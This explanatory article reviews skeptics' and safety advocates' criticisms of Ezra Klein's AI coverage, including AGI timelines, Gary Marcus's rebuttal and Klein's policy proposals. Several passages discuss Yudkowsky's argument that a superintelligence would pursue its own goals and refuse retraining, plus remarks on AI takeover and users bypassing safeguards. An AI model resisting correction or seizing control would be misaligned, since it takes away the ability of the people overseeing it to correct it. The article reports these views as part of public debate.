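# Criticisms of Ezra Klein's AI Coverage from Skeptics and Safety Advocates

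## What Klein has said about AI since 2023

Ezra Klein is an American journalist who writes a column for *The New York Times* and hosts its interview podcast, *The Ezra Klein Show*. He mainly covers politics. In March 2025 he told listeners that human-level AI was probably two or three years away, bringing a forecast from the technology world to people who follow, and sometimes make, public policy. AI skeptics doubt that such AI is near, that the idea is useful, or that the industry's account deserves trust. They replied that Klein had repeated the beliefs of insiders with a stake in AI, meaning people who work or have worked on it at a company or in government. Another criticism, associated with safety advocates, is that he raised an alarm without saying what anyone should do. These advocates think advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want action to prevent it.

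Ben Buchanan, Klein's guest in March 2025, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that definition as reasonable but rejected the forecast. *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, New York Times Opinion's blurb for the episode, sets a slightly higher bar, describing AGI as beating humans at almost any cognitive task. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. In March 2025, Klein's timeline for AGI was two to three years, or March 2027 to March 2028, so as of December 2026 that period had not begun.

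### Doubt and alarm in 2023

Klein's early doubts are clearest in *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution*, an early 2023 episode of The Ezra Klein Show with Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies. Marcus thinks AI is possible and desirable but that the industry is building it the wrong way. Klein found much of what chatbots wrote "surprisingly hollow, or maybe a little bit worse than that," and used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" to explain why. Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitters, who don't care what is true, from liars, who have to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. Klein said chatbots produced "content that has no real relationship to the truth."

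*A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (Bownds, 2023) excerpts more of the transcript, which changes how the remark reads. Klein was worried about relative costs. He said "we are going to drive the cost of bullshit to zero," while accurate information would cost as much to produce as before. Marcus said that Russian trolls had spent roughly $1 million a month during the 2016 election, and that for less than $500,000 they could now have their own version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and run it without limit. Klein also read out a passage in which Frankfurt says that a counterfeit may be an exact copy of the real thing and that its fault lies in how it was made. The comparison therefore doesn't assume any limit on how good AI output could become, or any view of when AGI might arrive.

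Klein also questioned his guest's argument. Marcus called the system behind ChatGPT "the king of pastiche," a machine that stitches together pieces of text with no internal model of the things they describe. He thought scaling, or training models with more computing power and data, would make the prose smoother without making it reliable. Klein asked whether people aren't kings of pastiche too. If someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, he said, his answer would mostly average out what he had read and heard. Marcus replied that people do have internal models of many subjects and keep updating them, as he was updating his model of Klein while they talked.

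In mid-March 2023, two days before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Klein published an alarmed column titled "This Changes Everything." He wrote that he could no longer picture the world 10 or 20 years ahead. He cited a survey in which about half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of human extinction, or some similarly permanent disempowerment, from loss of control over AI at 10 percent or more. He argued that humanity must either adapt faster or reach "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow the technology down, and added that even both together might not be enough. In Nonzero's *OK, it's time to freak out about AI*, Robert Wright counted Klein among those now "seriously freaked out." Wright shared the worry but pointed out that an enforceable slowdown would need China and the United States to agree, and some way to check that each was complying.

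Later that month, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out?*, Klein and Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, discussed whether to slow AI progress and what oversight might slow it. His June audio essay, *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ Theory of the Mind* (Klein, 2023), covered, among other things, why technologies that people expect to help so often hurt. The promotional text for a public talk, SVWC's *Ezra Klein with Willy Walker on AI*, used his phrase about a coming pace of change "far faster than is safe for society."

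Marcus later wrote that he missed "the old Ezra," but Klein's earlier position is hard to define. In the first three months of 2023, Klein compared chatbot output to bullshit and also warned that AI might escape human control. In 2025 he added a timeline. His two positions from 2023 are compatible, since a system can produce text without regard for truth and still be disruptive or dangerous.

### The March 2025 episode

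Klein opened his March 4, 2025 episode by saying that for a couple of months, people from AI labs, researchers who follow the labs' work and former White House officials had been contacting him to say that AGI was close. They had long expected it, but had thought it was five to fifteen years away. Now they expected it in two to three years, during Donald Trump's second term. They based this on the products the labs were releasing and on what they saw at work.

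Some of that shift is only time passing. A person who said "five years" in 2022 and never changed their mind would have said "two" in 2025. The real change is that people who had allowed for as long as fifteen years no longer did.

Klein then said he thought these people were right. Listeners who had been telling themselves that AGI wasn't coming should "question that," he said, and there was a good chance that in hindsight "A.I. will have been the thing that matters" about the period. He also said the country was not prepared, partly because it was unclear what preparing would mean. Nobody knew how labor markets would respond, which country would get to AGI first, or how AGI would affect war and peace.

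Besides his sources, Klein drew on his own test of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report from what it finds. He had asked it for a paper on the tension between James Madison's constitutional design and today's nationalized, polarized parties. It produced one in minutes, and Klein judged the result at least as good as the median of what teams he had worked with could produce in days. He was well placed to judge because he had written a book on polarization, and the comparison with paid human work was more telling to his audience than a benchmark score would have been. But the test provides little evidence about the rest of "almost any cognitive task," because it was a single report that tested synthesis on a subject with a large existing literature.

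Buchanan had been the top AI adviser in the Biden White House and was one of the people who had contacted Klein. Klein said he invited him because he had no connection to an AI lab and had been at the center of government policy on AI. Buchanan did not love the term AGI, but he expected systems that matched it within the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. Timothy B. Lee, who once worked for Klein, summarized this view more loosely in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, writing that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade.

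Klein and Buchanan spent most of the conversation on policy and took the forecast as given. Buchanan defended American leadership in AI, including export controls on advanced chips, arguing that "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" would follow from AGI. He worried about lax AI security at San Francisco house parties and about the threat to people's rights from unchecked use of the technology. He also argued that safety rules had helped the early railroad industry. Klein sometimes pushed in the other direction, calling it "slightly damning" that Biden's staff had not used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in writing their confidential memos.

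Klein's sharpest exchange with Buchanan, a former White House adviser, was about what to do. Buchanan said his team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office and that its successors would have to deal with. Klein answered with a complaint about AI policy talk in general, which the forum LessWrong reproduced in a post named after the episode, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said people tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive within two to three years, but their answers turn vague when he asks what should follow. Buchanan replied that the subject called for "intellectual humility," and that a person could "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that AGI was coming soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Klein had thus raised on air the same complaint that safety advocates would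 bring against him, that he warns about AI without proposing a policy.

### Sources, host and headline

Critics often answer the episode as if it made a single claim. There are at least three in it, and they need different evidence.

If Klein described his sources accurately, by early 2025 many people in and around the labs had come to expect AGI sooner than they once did, whether or not they were right. But his sample was clearly biased, because these people called him out of a sense of urgency, and a researcher who thought AGI was thirty years away had no reason to call.

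Klein asserted that the sources were right. That claim is his own, and he didn't try to attribute it to them. Still, some of the stronger wording that critics attribute to him needs context. Marcus quotes the line about a technology "landing in a two- to three-year time frame" as Klein's own claim, but in the LessWrong excerpt Klein is describing how other people open a conversation. The New York Times Opinion blurb could be misread in a similar way, because its first sentence states flatly that AGI is arriving in a couple of years, and only the next one adds that this is what people tell him.

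The headline, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming," is much stronger than both. A government can only know what is true, and nobody could establish in March 2025 that AGI was on its way. Buchanan's "quite likely" was a judgment of probability. He had also been out of office for six weeks, so he could not speak for the government at the time. A commenter under the LessWrong post objected for a different reason. The commenter argued that a government that truly understood what the labs were saying would be taking drastic action, and concluded that the actual government "hasn't a clue."

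AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of the industry's use of the idea of AGI, cites Klein's episode in a footnote to support the claim that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of American firms racing toward AGI. That claim is about what governments did for companies, which is quite different from what Klein said about timing.

Klein's own position was also less sweeping than the headline. On March 7, three days after the episode, he recorded Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025) with the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested layoffs as an early step. Klein said the government first had to decide what the AI was for, and that the answer would differ by agency. His example was drug development. He thought that within five to ten years, AI tools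 should be producing molecules much more likely to get through trials. The government would then need more capacity to test them, including easier access to lab animals and human subjects, because there would be too many good candidates for the next stage of the process to handle. Some offices would therefore have to grow, even if others could shrink.

Klein wanted to see the technology working before anyone lost a job to it. He said that in most cases AI was not yet ready for the government to build into core systems, and he doubted that Sam Altman's idea of billion-dollar companies with a handful of staff would carry over to the Social Security Administration in 2027. That year falls within the period when he thought AGI might arrive. He evidently thought that AI might be able to do almost any cognitive task by then, but that a large agency still could not run on it. His more skeptical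 critics also stress this gap between invention and use.

### Later work, 2025–2026

The dispute since then has turned mainly on these interviews and one column:

- **October 2025:** an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on what Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, describes as AI too smart for humans to contain.
- **February 24, 2026:** The Ezra Klein Show's *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, on AI that completes tasks on its own.
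- **By October 8, 2026:** an interview with David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI's safety staff, which Josh Marshall recommended that day in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*.
- **October 9, 2026:** The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI resembles earlier revolutionary technologies.
- **October 18, 2026:** the column "Would You Press This Button?", which, as summarized by Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, asks whether prosperity is worth the loss of human control.

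## The skeptics' charge that Klein trusted insiders too much

Four writers responded to Klein's March 2025 episode by arguing, for different reasons, that he should have trusted his sources less. Gary Marcus thought the sources were wrong about the technology. The others doubted that people in the AI industry had ever been good at forecasting, that "AGI" meant anything definite, or that the forecast would have been so appealing in calmer times.

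### Marcus's case against the timeline

Marcus published his reply the day after the episode. Using Buchanan's definition, he put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero." He complained that Klein had supported his view with little more than a good experience with Deep Research and what people in industry and government had told him. Marcus thought neither group was reliable. AI companies need investors to think AGI is close because their valuations are hard to justify otherwise, and he believed the companies had persuaded many officials who lacked the technical background to judge.

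If Marcus is right about the officials, Klein's government sources add little to his industry ones, because both groups are repeating the same belief. Buchanan would then be a less independent source, and Klein had invited him partly because he had no connection to a lab. But Marcus gave no evidence about how Buchanan had reached his view.

Marcus's own estimate rested on four abilities that he thought AGI must have and that current models lacked:

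- applying abstractions to new cases, however little those cases resemble the training data
- reasoning reliably over abstractions
- keeping track of individuals and their properties without hallucinating, or making things up
- understanding complex syntax and meaning

He had drawn up the same list for his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and said nobody had since found a "principled solution" to any of the four.

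Marcus illustrated the first with long multiplication. Researchers had given o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, multiplication problems of many sizes, and it failed on long ones, such as a 20-digit number times a 19-digit number. The same procedure works for numbers of any length, so a system that had learned it should handle long numbers as well as short ones. A system that relies on similar examples will do worse as those examples become rarer. Marcus chose arithmetic because it makes this difference easy to see. In most subjects, outsiders can't tell whether a correct answer reflects general understanding or is a slightly altered copy of something in the training data, because AI companies don't share that data.

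People make arithmetic mistakes too. Marcus replied that AGI shouldn't, and that a system this unreliable at arithmetic would be as unreliable at everything else. The first claim holds AGI to a higher standard than the definition he had accepted, which requires only what a human can do. The second draws a very broad conclusion from one task. He also noted that o1 had done better than the older GPT-4o, and guessed that OpenAI had given it extra training in mathematics. But a company that can fix weaknesses one subject at a time might get most of the way to AGI without a principled solution to any of them.

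Marcus saw three possibilities. All the problems could be solved more or less at once, which he compared to a Sidney Harris cartoon about a proof that relies on a miracle. Some could be solved in two or three years and others later. Or AGI could be impossible. He thought the second was by far the most plausible, because the problems had persisted for a quarter of a century and half a trillion dollars of spending hadn't solved them.

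"Almost zero" follows only if AGI requires all four abilities and at least one stays out of reach until 2028. The history makes the second condition plausible. The first is shakier, because people also make things up and misread complicated sentences, yet they can do almost any human cognitive task. His three scenarios leave out the possibility that a model's errors become rare enough not to matter, even though nobody has solved the underlying problem. He also claimed more than he needed to, since Klein would still have been too confident if the true chance had been one in five.

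### What the episode left out

Marcus also complained that Klein and Buchanan had not discussed the arguments against a short timeline, and he listed eleven they had left out. This complaint could be fair even if his own forecast was wrong.

Several of the skeptics' points concerned scaling. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Fortune* had reported that Orion, the OpenAI project meant to produce GPT-5, was late and disappointing. OpenAI apparently released it as GPT-4.5, at a high price and to mixed reviews. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was 15 times the size of Grok 2 and had also disappointed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the investor Marc Andreessen had made comments suggesting that simply adding computing power and data was bringing diminishing returns. Nadella had also acknowledged that AI had so far had little effect on GDP.

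Nadella and Andreessen, both insiders with large stakes in AI, were speaking against their own interests here. Klein could therefore have found doubts about the pace of progress within the industry.

The skeptics also questioned the quality of current products. Colin Fraser, an engineer at Meta, told Marcus that o3, the model behind Deep Research, had "failed miserably" whenever he tested it on something verifiable, though he was deliberately trying to trip it up. Klein had tested Deep Research on tensions in the American constitutional system, a topic with no answer key. Both tests could be accurate, since a tool can write a good overview and still get specific facts wrong.

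Marcus was right that listeners should have heard some of this. Klein told a large audience that he agreed with a disputed forecast, and he could have spent a few minutes on why others disputed it. But flaws in the products of early 2025 are weak evidence about the products of 2027 or 2028. The evidence of diminishing returns was more relevant, because the insiders were extrapolating from past progress.

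### What depends on the date

Marcus argued that the export controls on chips and large infrastructure investments Klein and Buchanan had discussed rested almost entirely on the assumptions that AGI was near and that large language models would lead to it. If those assumptions were wrong, the United States might be wasting resources and picking fights over the wrong technology. He wanted the country to hedge by funding research into approaches other than scaling, and he was disappointed that the episode barely mentioned research while the Trump administration was dismantling American scientific institutions. He also doubted that reaching AGI a few months early would give a country a lasting advantage, since competitors had lately been copying each advance almost immediately.

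The argument works better for infrastructure than for chips. A data center built for demand that arrives ten years late may never pay for itself. But a government that doesn't expect AGI could still want chip export controls to keep a rival from improving the military and intelligence uses of ordinary AI. Buchanan's case for American leadership also covered "transformative A.I." that might fall short of AGI.

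Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, had the opposite worry. In a post on X about Klein's episode, he suggested that leaders and policymakers were failing to consider AGI "a real possibility in the near future." Marcus called this absurd, pointing to Buchanan, Musk's influence in the new administration, the heads of the leading AI companies, and the research centers that the American and British governments had set up largely because they thought AGI might be close. He thought policymakers were neglecting the possibility that AGI was not near.

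Marcus showed that powerful people were talking about AGI, but not that they were planning for it, and Buchanan had no detailed plan for 2027. Interest was also uneven. In January 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver complained that Bernie Sanders had tweeted about AI only once, in passing, and that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's concerns amounted to a single tweet about deepfakes. So Mollick had a point about much of Congress, even if Marcus was right about the White House and Silicon Valley.

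### The insiders' record

The journalist Max Read quoted Silver's complaint in his newsletter, Read Max, the week of Klein's episode. He saw Silver, Klein and the technology writer Casey Newton as part of a backlash to the AI backlash. In his account, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a wave of hype, and many people turned against AI after the promised upheaval failed to arrive on schedule. Now prominent writers were telling those people to take AI seriously.

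Read's main objection to Klein's sources was that insiders "have been whispering stuff like this for years." He concluded that their timelines deserved little trust, however clever the insiders were. Benjamin Riley, whose guide to AI's critics Read recommends, wrote in his own review of the episode that "delusional, overconfident predictions" had appeared regularly "since the dawn of AI itself," a line Marcus quotes.

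These arguments hold only if earlier forecasts failed and today's forecasters are no better than their predecessors. Riley's history supports the first condition for the field as a whole, but it is less clear that the condition holds for Klein's sources, who had previously expected AGI in five to fifteen years. A forecast of that length made in 2022 could not have failed by March 2025. Read's clearest example of a failed prediction, that AI would wipe out "the bottom third of performers in jobs done on computers" within 24 months, came from what he describes as AI hustlers on Twitter, not from researchers at a lab. Marcus cited driverless cars, which still weren't available in most of the United States after more than a decade of promises. They were late, but they were available in some places.

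A record of premature forecasts is a reason to add years to the insiders' estimates, but it doesn't show how many to add. It also can't rule out a short timeline, because a new forecast can be right even after decades of premature ones.

Newton had made a case for listening to insiders in December 2024, arguing that outside critics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while the people building the systems kept extending those abilities. Lab employees see models before the public does, so they can usefully report what the next model can do, but they can't observe a system that nobody has built yet. Klein's sources mixed observation with prediction when they went from what they saw at work to a date for AGI.

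Read also thought Klein had overrated Deep Research because its output looked so authoritative. He quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that people had once mistaken chatbots' fluency for ability and were now doing the same with long reports, without appreciating how hard it is to fact-check ten pages. Read noticed that Klein had compared the tool with teams who worked for him, not with himself, and wrote that AI "has a way of making people think like bosses."

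Still, Read said that models had become much more reliable since 2022 and that he used them to make and clean up transcripts.

### The word "AGI" and the Microsoft contract

Read wished journalists would stop using the term "AGI." He said it had no universal test and no widely accepted definition that wasn't circular. People used it to mean the apocalypse, a powerful new chatbot or a future upheaval in the labor market. He thought the term also made a gradual process sound like a single event, so readers waited anxiously for a deadline instead of looking at how existing institutions were already shaping AI.

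Read expanded on this in an April 2025 Q&A with the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He conceded that people in the industry do talk about AGI, but said journalists should keep some distance from them and not adopt their framework uncritically. Telling readers that AGI is coming helps AI companies raise money. It may also influence the bosses, politicians and investors who hope AI will cut labor costs. Read thought that a small group of these people would decide whether AI replaced workers, and that journalists still had some influence over them. He added that a writer could drop the term "AGI" without denying that AI was powerful.

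His best-known example was a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened, and the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," was too vague. According to documents reported by *The Information* in December 2024, the companies agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, or about $100 billion.

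OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to declare that the company had passed the test, so Read thought Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, might benefit directly from loose talk about AGI.

The companies have since dropped the clause. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft announced an amended deal that gave it a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone.

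Klein probably didn't affect the clause, even while it was in force. The contract had its own definition of AGI, and his saying that AGI was still two or three years away would hardly have helped OpenAI's board declare that it had arrived. Read's point about fundraising is stronger, and it still applies without the contract.

The contract does show how far apart definitions can be. A system could earn a company $100 billion while failing at many things people can do, and one that did nearly all of them could earn far less if competitors sold something just as good. Read went further, telling CJR that he didn't think the term meant anything. If he's right, his objection counts against Marcus as well as Klein, since a claim that AGI has almost no chance of arriving by 2028 would be meaningless too. Buchanan's definition seems good enough for debating that claim, because people who disagree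 about what counts as "almost any" cognitive task can still recognize a system that clearly falls short.

### Karpf's suspicion of a convenient miracle

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, raised a different objection in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*. He didn't claim to know that Klein was wrong, and he accepted that Klein's sources were sincere and had information he lacked, though he noted that insiders tend to be believers and have incentives to be optimistic. He was skeptical because of "the sheer convenience of the proposal."

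Karpf was writing as the federal government was being dismantled and a weakened public health agency was facing a measles outbreak. He also thought NATO was functionally over. AGI would offer a way out of almost all of these problems. Perhaps AI could soon run air traffic control if the government could no longer staff it, and help invent a new source of energy if its own demand for electricity ruined the climate targets. Karpf heard a "faint hint of desperation" in the insiders' remarks, as if AGI had to be coming because nothing else could fix things.

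Karpf traced this reasoning to venture capital. An investor can assume that a particular future will arrive, work backward to the breakthroughs it would need, and bet on companies pursuing them, accepting that most of the bets may fail. He thought a government shouldn't plan this way, because research doesn't produce breakthroughs on a deadline and solving one hard problem usually exposes several more.

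None of this bears directly on whether the forecast is true, since a comforting prediction can also be correct. The forecast's convenience is a reason to doubt it only if people believe it because it is convenient, in which case their belief reflects their hopes and isn't evidence about AI. There is some reason to suspect this of technology executives who answer questions about climate change by saying that AI will solve it. It is harder to suspect of Klein's sources, who were already expecting AGI well before the crises of early 2025. Their timelines did shorten at around the time of those crises, but they attributed the change to new products and what they were seeing at work.

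The argument fits Klein even less well. He was warning that the country was unprepared, and he didn't claim that AGI would rescue it. Three days after the episode, he said on Conversations with Tyler that he didn't accept the argument that DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting effort, was preparing the government for AGI. He worried that it was breaking things that AI was not about to fix. Karpf makes much the same point with his air traffic example.

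Karpf also wrote that looking toward a "digital God" was an excuse to look away from disasters already under way. AI Now Institute similarly argues that governments can use the race to AGI as an excuse for inaction on the AI that people already live with. But if Klein's sources were right that AGI was likely to arrive soon, preparing for it was also urgent. Karpf's case for putting present crises first therefore needs an independent reason to doubt that forecast, of the kind Marcus tried to supply.

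### Klein's answers

Klein had tried to answer skeptics in advance. "It's not web3. It's not vaporware," he said in his introduction, adding that much of what he described was "already here, right now." Web3 was a heavily promoted plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency technology, and vaporware is a product a company announces but never delivers.

Read replied that Klein hadn't said whom he was answering. Newton had at least mentioned Marcus, though he admitted that Marcus didn't quite say AI was "fake and sucks." Read thought all these columns were really aimed at general dismissiveness on social media and ignored the more rigorous critics.

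Klein's answer works against people who think AI is a scam. The Last Invention's podcast episode *The AI Skeptics* (2026) treats them as one of three camps. Another camp, which includes Marcus, thinks language models can't reach AGI without new ideas, and the third thinks AI is powerful but institutions will be slow to adopt it. Someone in either of the last two camps can agree that AI is real and already here and still reject Klein's timeline. Klein had asserted in two short sentences that AI differs from crypto, and Read told CJR that he would like a prominent believer to explain at length why AI would transform the world when crypto had not.

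Klein's only known direct reply to any of the four critics is an email to Marcus. Marcus had praised Buchanan's call for "intellectual humility," reading it as gentle pushback against Klein's certainty about the timeline. Klein suggested that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to do more than about when AGI would arrive. Marcus added this to his post and said that Klein "may well be right," though he still thought the advice should apply more broadly. The transcript supports Klein's reading, because Buchanan was explaining why he had no 14-point plan and said in the same answer that a person could reasonably expect the technology "pretty soon." But the email did not address Marcus's technical argument or his list of omissions.

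Klein's later interviews partly filled the gap. In October 2025 he asked Eliezer Yudkowsky about critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. Newport, one of those critics, noted the question. According to The Ezra Klein Show's description of its February 2026 interview with Jack Clark, there were "few signs" of AI nearing a plateau, but it wasn't clear whether the new agents made people more productive. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so Klein was still relying on insiders to explain the technology.

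## The complaint that Klein raised an alarm without a policy

The skeptics wanted Klein to doubt his forecast. A different complaint takes the forecast seriously and asks why he did so little with it. The argument has three steps:

1. If AGI is probably near and could be catastrophic, governments should take strong action now.
2. Klein believes that AGI is near and dangerous.
3. He therefore owes his audience a view on what that action should be.

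Marcus would reject the first step, because he thinks policy based on a short timeline rests on a false premise. For people who accept the timeline, the second step is the weakest. In March 2025 Klein said AGI was probably two to three years away, but his warning was mainly that the country was unprepared. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), a December episode of The Last Invention, he said he took the risk of human extinction seriously but did not believe in a "fast takeoff," in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence almost overnight. Someone with those views has less reason to demand emergency measures than someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

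As for the third step, a journalist can usually report a danger without prescribing a remedy. But Klein said on the podcast that he tries to make arguments that would lead to better politics and policy. By that standard, a warning without a policy would be a failing.

### Who has made the complaint

Few published critics have made this complaint about Klein, and it can't be attributed to the AI safety movement as a whole. The closest match is a comment on the LessWrong post about the Buchanan episode, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. The commenter wrote that a government that understood the situation would want to "nationalize/ban this before the AGI labs overthrow/kill us all." The commenter argued that even someone who dismissed the idea of an AI takeover should notice that the labs were promising to upend the existing balance of power.

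The commenter was very skeptical of the labs' claims, but thought that any reasonable person should give superintelligence at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and called that "risk enough." This version of the argument doesn't depend on a confident forecast, so it applies easily to Klein, who thought AGI was likely by then. But the commenter directed it at the government. The person who posted the excerpt called the conversation an "excellent back and forth."

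Better-known safety advocates have not obviously been harder on Klein. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and its risks, listed Klein's interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky without comment in *AI #138 Part 2* (2025). Listeners sympathetic to Yudkowsky who discussed the interview online mostly criticized his answers, and one counted Klein among the mainstream pundits most sympathetic to their concerns.

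The complaint is therefore best treated as an argument that a safety advocate could make, and Klein's record is the way to test it.

### What Klein proposed in 2023

"This Changes Everything" told readers that humanity had to adapt faster or agree to slow AI down, but an enforceable slowdown needs a mechanism. Klein suggested some mechanisms four months later in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), when the host, Rob Wiblin, reminded him that he had seemed positive about slowing AI progress in March and asked how to do it.

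Klein said he would slow AI by "forcing it to be better." He thought "We're going to slow you down" was a losing political position, and so was a pause justified by the fear that AI would kill everybody. He preferred a rule that a company must "achieve X before you can release a product," according to the 80,000 Hours transcript. His example of X was interpretability, or being able to explain why a system produces the output it does. Congress could require it for AI that does certain things, and companies would have to slow down because they didn't yet know how to provide it. Klein admitted that it might be impossible. He noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had heard the same warning and kept explainability in his framework anyway, and Klein said he wanted it too.

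Klein also wanted more attention to liability. Social media companies have almost none for what their users post, and he doubted that AI companies should get the same protection, because so much depends on how a company builds the underlying model. He gave the example of a microwave, whose manufacturer isn't responsible if someone hits another person with it, but is responsible if it explodes because it was badly built, even if a four-year-old was pounding on all the buttons. Similarly, an AI developer would be liable for harms that it should reasonably have predicted, prevented or tested for, but not for everything anyone did with its model. Companies would then want a record of thorough testing to show a court.

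Klein applied this standard to biological weapons. He didn't think the models of 2023 were good enough to really help someone build one. If they had been, he said, releasing them would have been negligent, because the companies knew that users could get around the safeguards.

Klein endorsed these policies, although he left the legal details to others. They were also close to what some safety advocates wanted. Two years later, Mowshowitz argued that people should be able to sue when an AI company fails to take reasonable care, especially if its model causes or enables a catastrophe. He also thought that demands for very long or premature pauses had helped turn people against the cause. Safety advocates could still find Klein's proposals too weak, but he had done more than raise an alarm.

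Klein expected Congress to pass little AI legislation until something went wrong, such as a death, an infrastructure failure or an enormous scam. It would then use whatever ideas were available from people it trusted. He advised people worried about AI to put their ideas "on the shelf, not in your drawer," as the 80,000 Hours highlights put it, and to get to know the congressional staff who might use them. This may be good advice about Congress, but it doesn't work for a disaster so large that nobody can legislate afterward. Klein acknowledged that his scenario would not be relevant if AI suddenly killed everyone.

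### Buchanan and Cowen in 2025

By March 2025 Klein expected AGI sooner than he had before, and he was asking other people for a plan. He told Buchanan that the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back, since everything was voluntary and it had asked only for safety data. He wondered whether the policy debate was "about anything" apart from its tone. Buchanan didn't think expecting AGI soon obliged anyone to have a detailed plan for it. He defended export controls on chips as a way to gain time. He also defended the AI Safety Institute, a federal body the Biden administration had created, as something later administrations could use.

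Klein was right to press Buchanan. Someone who says a technology may transform the world within three years should be able to name some decisions that will come up in that time. But in this exchange Klein only asked for stronger policies. He did not suggest the release requirements or liability rules he had favored in 2023, either of which would have given Buchanan something definite to accept or reject.

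He was more specific three days later on Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Besides wanting more capacity for drug trials, he said he wanted the government to make it easier to hire, fire and reorganize. He also objected to cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where people he knew had been recovering money for scam victims, because he thought AI was about to make scams much easier.

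Cowen asked Klein whether he could support a foreign aid agency with 350 employees "plus AGI." Klein could imagine it, but he pointed out that the AGI would contribute hardly anything. Most of the improvement would come from setting clear goals and being willing to reorganize the bureaucracy, which the government could already do. These are reasonable plans for a government that uses AI. But apart from the point about scams, they do little to protect anyone from AI, and none would keep a company from releasing a dangerous model.

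### Yudkowsky's remedy and Klein's alternative

Yudkowsky had a much simpler policy of not building superintelligence. He has warned for decades that such a system would pursue its own goals, and he thinks its main goal would not be for people to live happily. When he came on Klein's show in October 2025, Klein questioned whether the problem was that hard. Klein suggested that gradual improvement might go a long way, since current models mostly do what people want and developers can keep correcting them.

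Yudkowsky's allies answer that feedback works only while people can still give it, and that nobody can retrain a superintelligence that doesn't want to change. One sympathetic listener complained that Klein and Yudkowsky hardly discussed this, even though it undercut much of Klein's case.

Klein gave his view of the remedy two months later on The Last Invention. He didn't think a halt was possible or plausible, and wasn't sure it was desirable. He thought the best way to take existential risk seriously was to work on nearer problems. He argued that people who use chatbots to organize a desk or cheat on homework find it harder to believe that AI will kill them, so warnings about extinction lose force as AI spreads. He also argued that a society that can't regulate chatbots for seven-year-olds is unlikely to handle a superintelligence. He compared working on nearer problems first to starting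 at the gym with hand weights instead of trying for a world record in the deadlift.

Asked for a policy agenda, he said there was no "one true policy agenda sitting in somebody's cupboard somewhere." But he did endorse some measures:

- **Testing and oversight:** society should be able to find out what new systems can do, what is happening inside the labs, and whether the labs are secure against espionage.
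- **Children:** companies should verify users' ages and face tough limits on the AI they offer to minors, with stringent accountability for products aimed at them.

Klein predicted serious disruption to jobs but didn't propose a remedy. He mentioned universal basic income only as something that might follow if AI ended wage labor, and said it would make no sense to legislate for that now.

Klein himself gave a strong reason to doubt that testing would be enough. He said policymakers had three goals for AI, "make it fast, make it safe, make it ours," and usually put beating China first. He thought they had persuaded themselves that American AI would be safe AI and that they had to hurry to get it, so they were unlikely to "pull that fire alarm" even if testing gave them reason to. A safety advocate could fairly ask what would make them pull it, and Klein's only answer was to build the habit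 of regulation.

The supposedly easy cases may also be harder than he suggested. In the fall of 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064, a strong bill on children's use of chatbots, and signed a weaker one, SB 243. SB 243 requires companies to have procedures against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Mowshowitz thought AB 1064 was a bad idea, partly because it required that a chatbot not be "foreseeably capable" of putting validation ahead of accuracy, which might be impossible. He considered SB 243 plausibly good but not urgent. So even people who want regulation can disagree about these cases, and it isn't clear how much a government would learn about controlling superintelligence by requiring such reminders.

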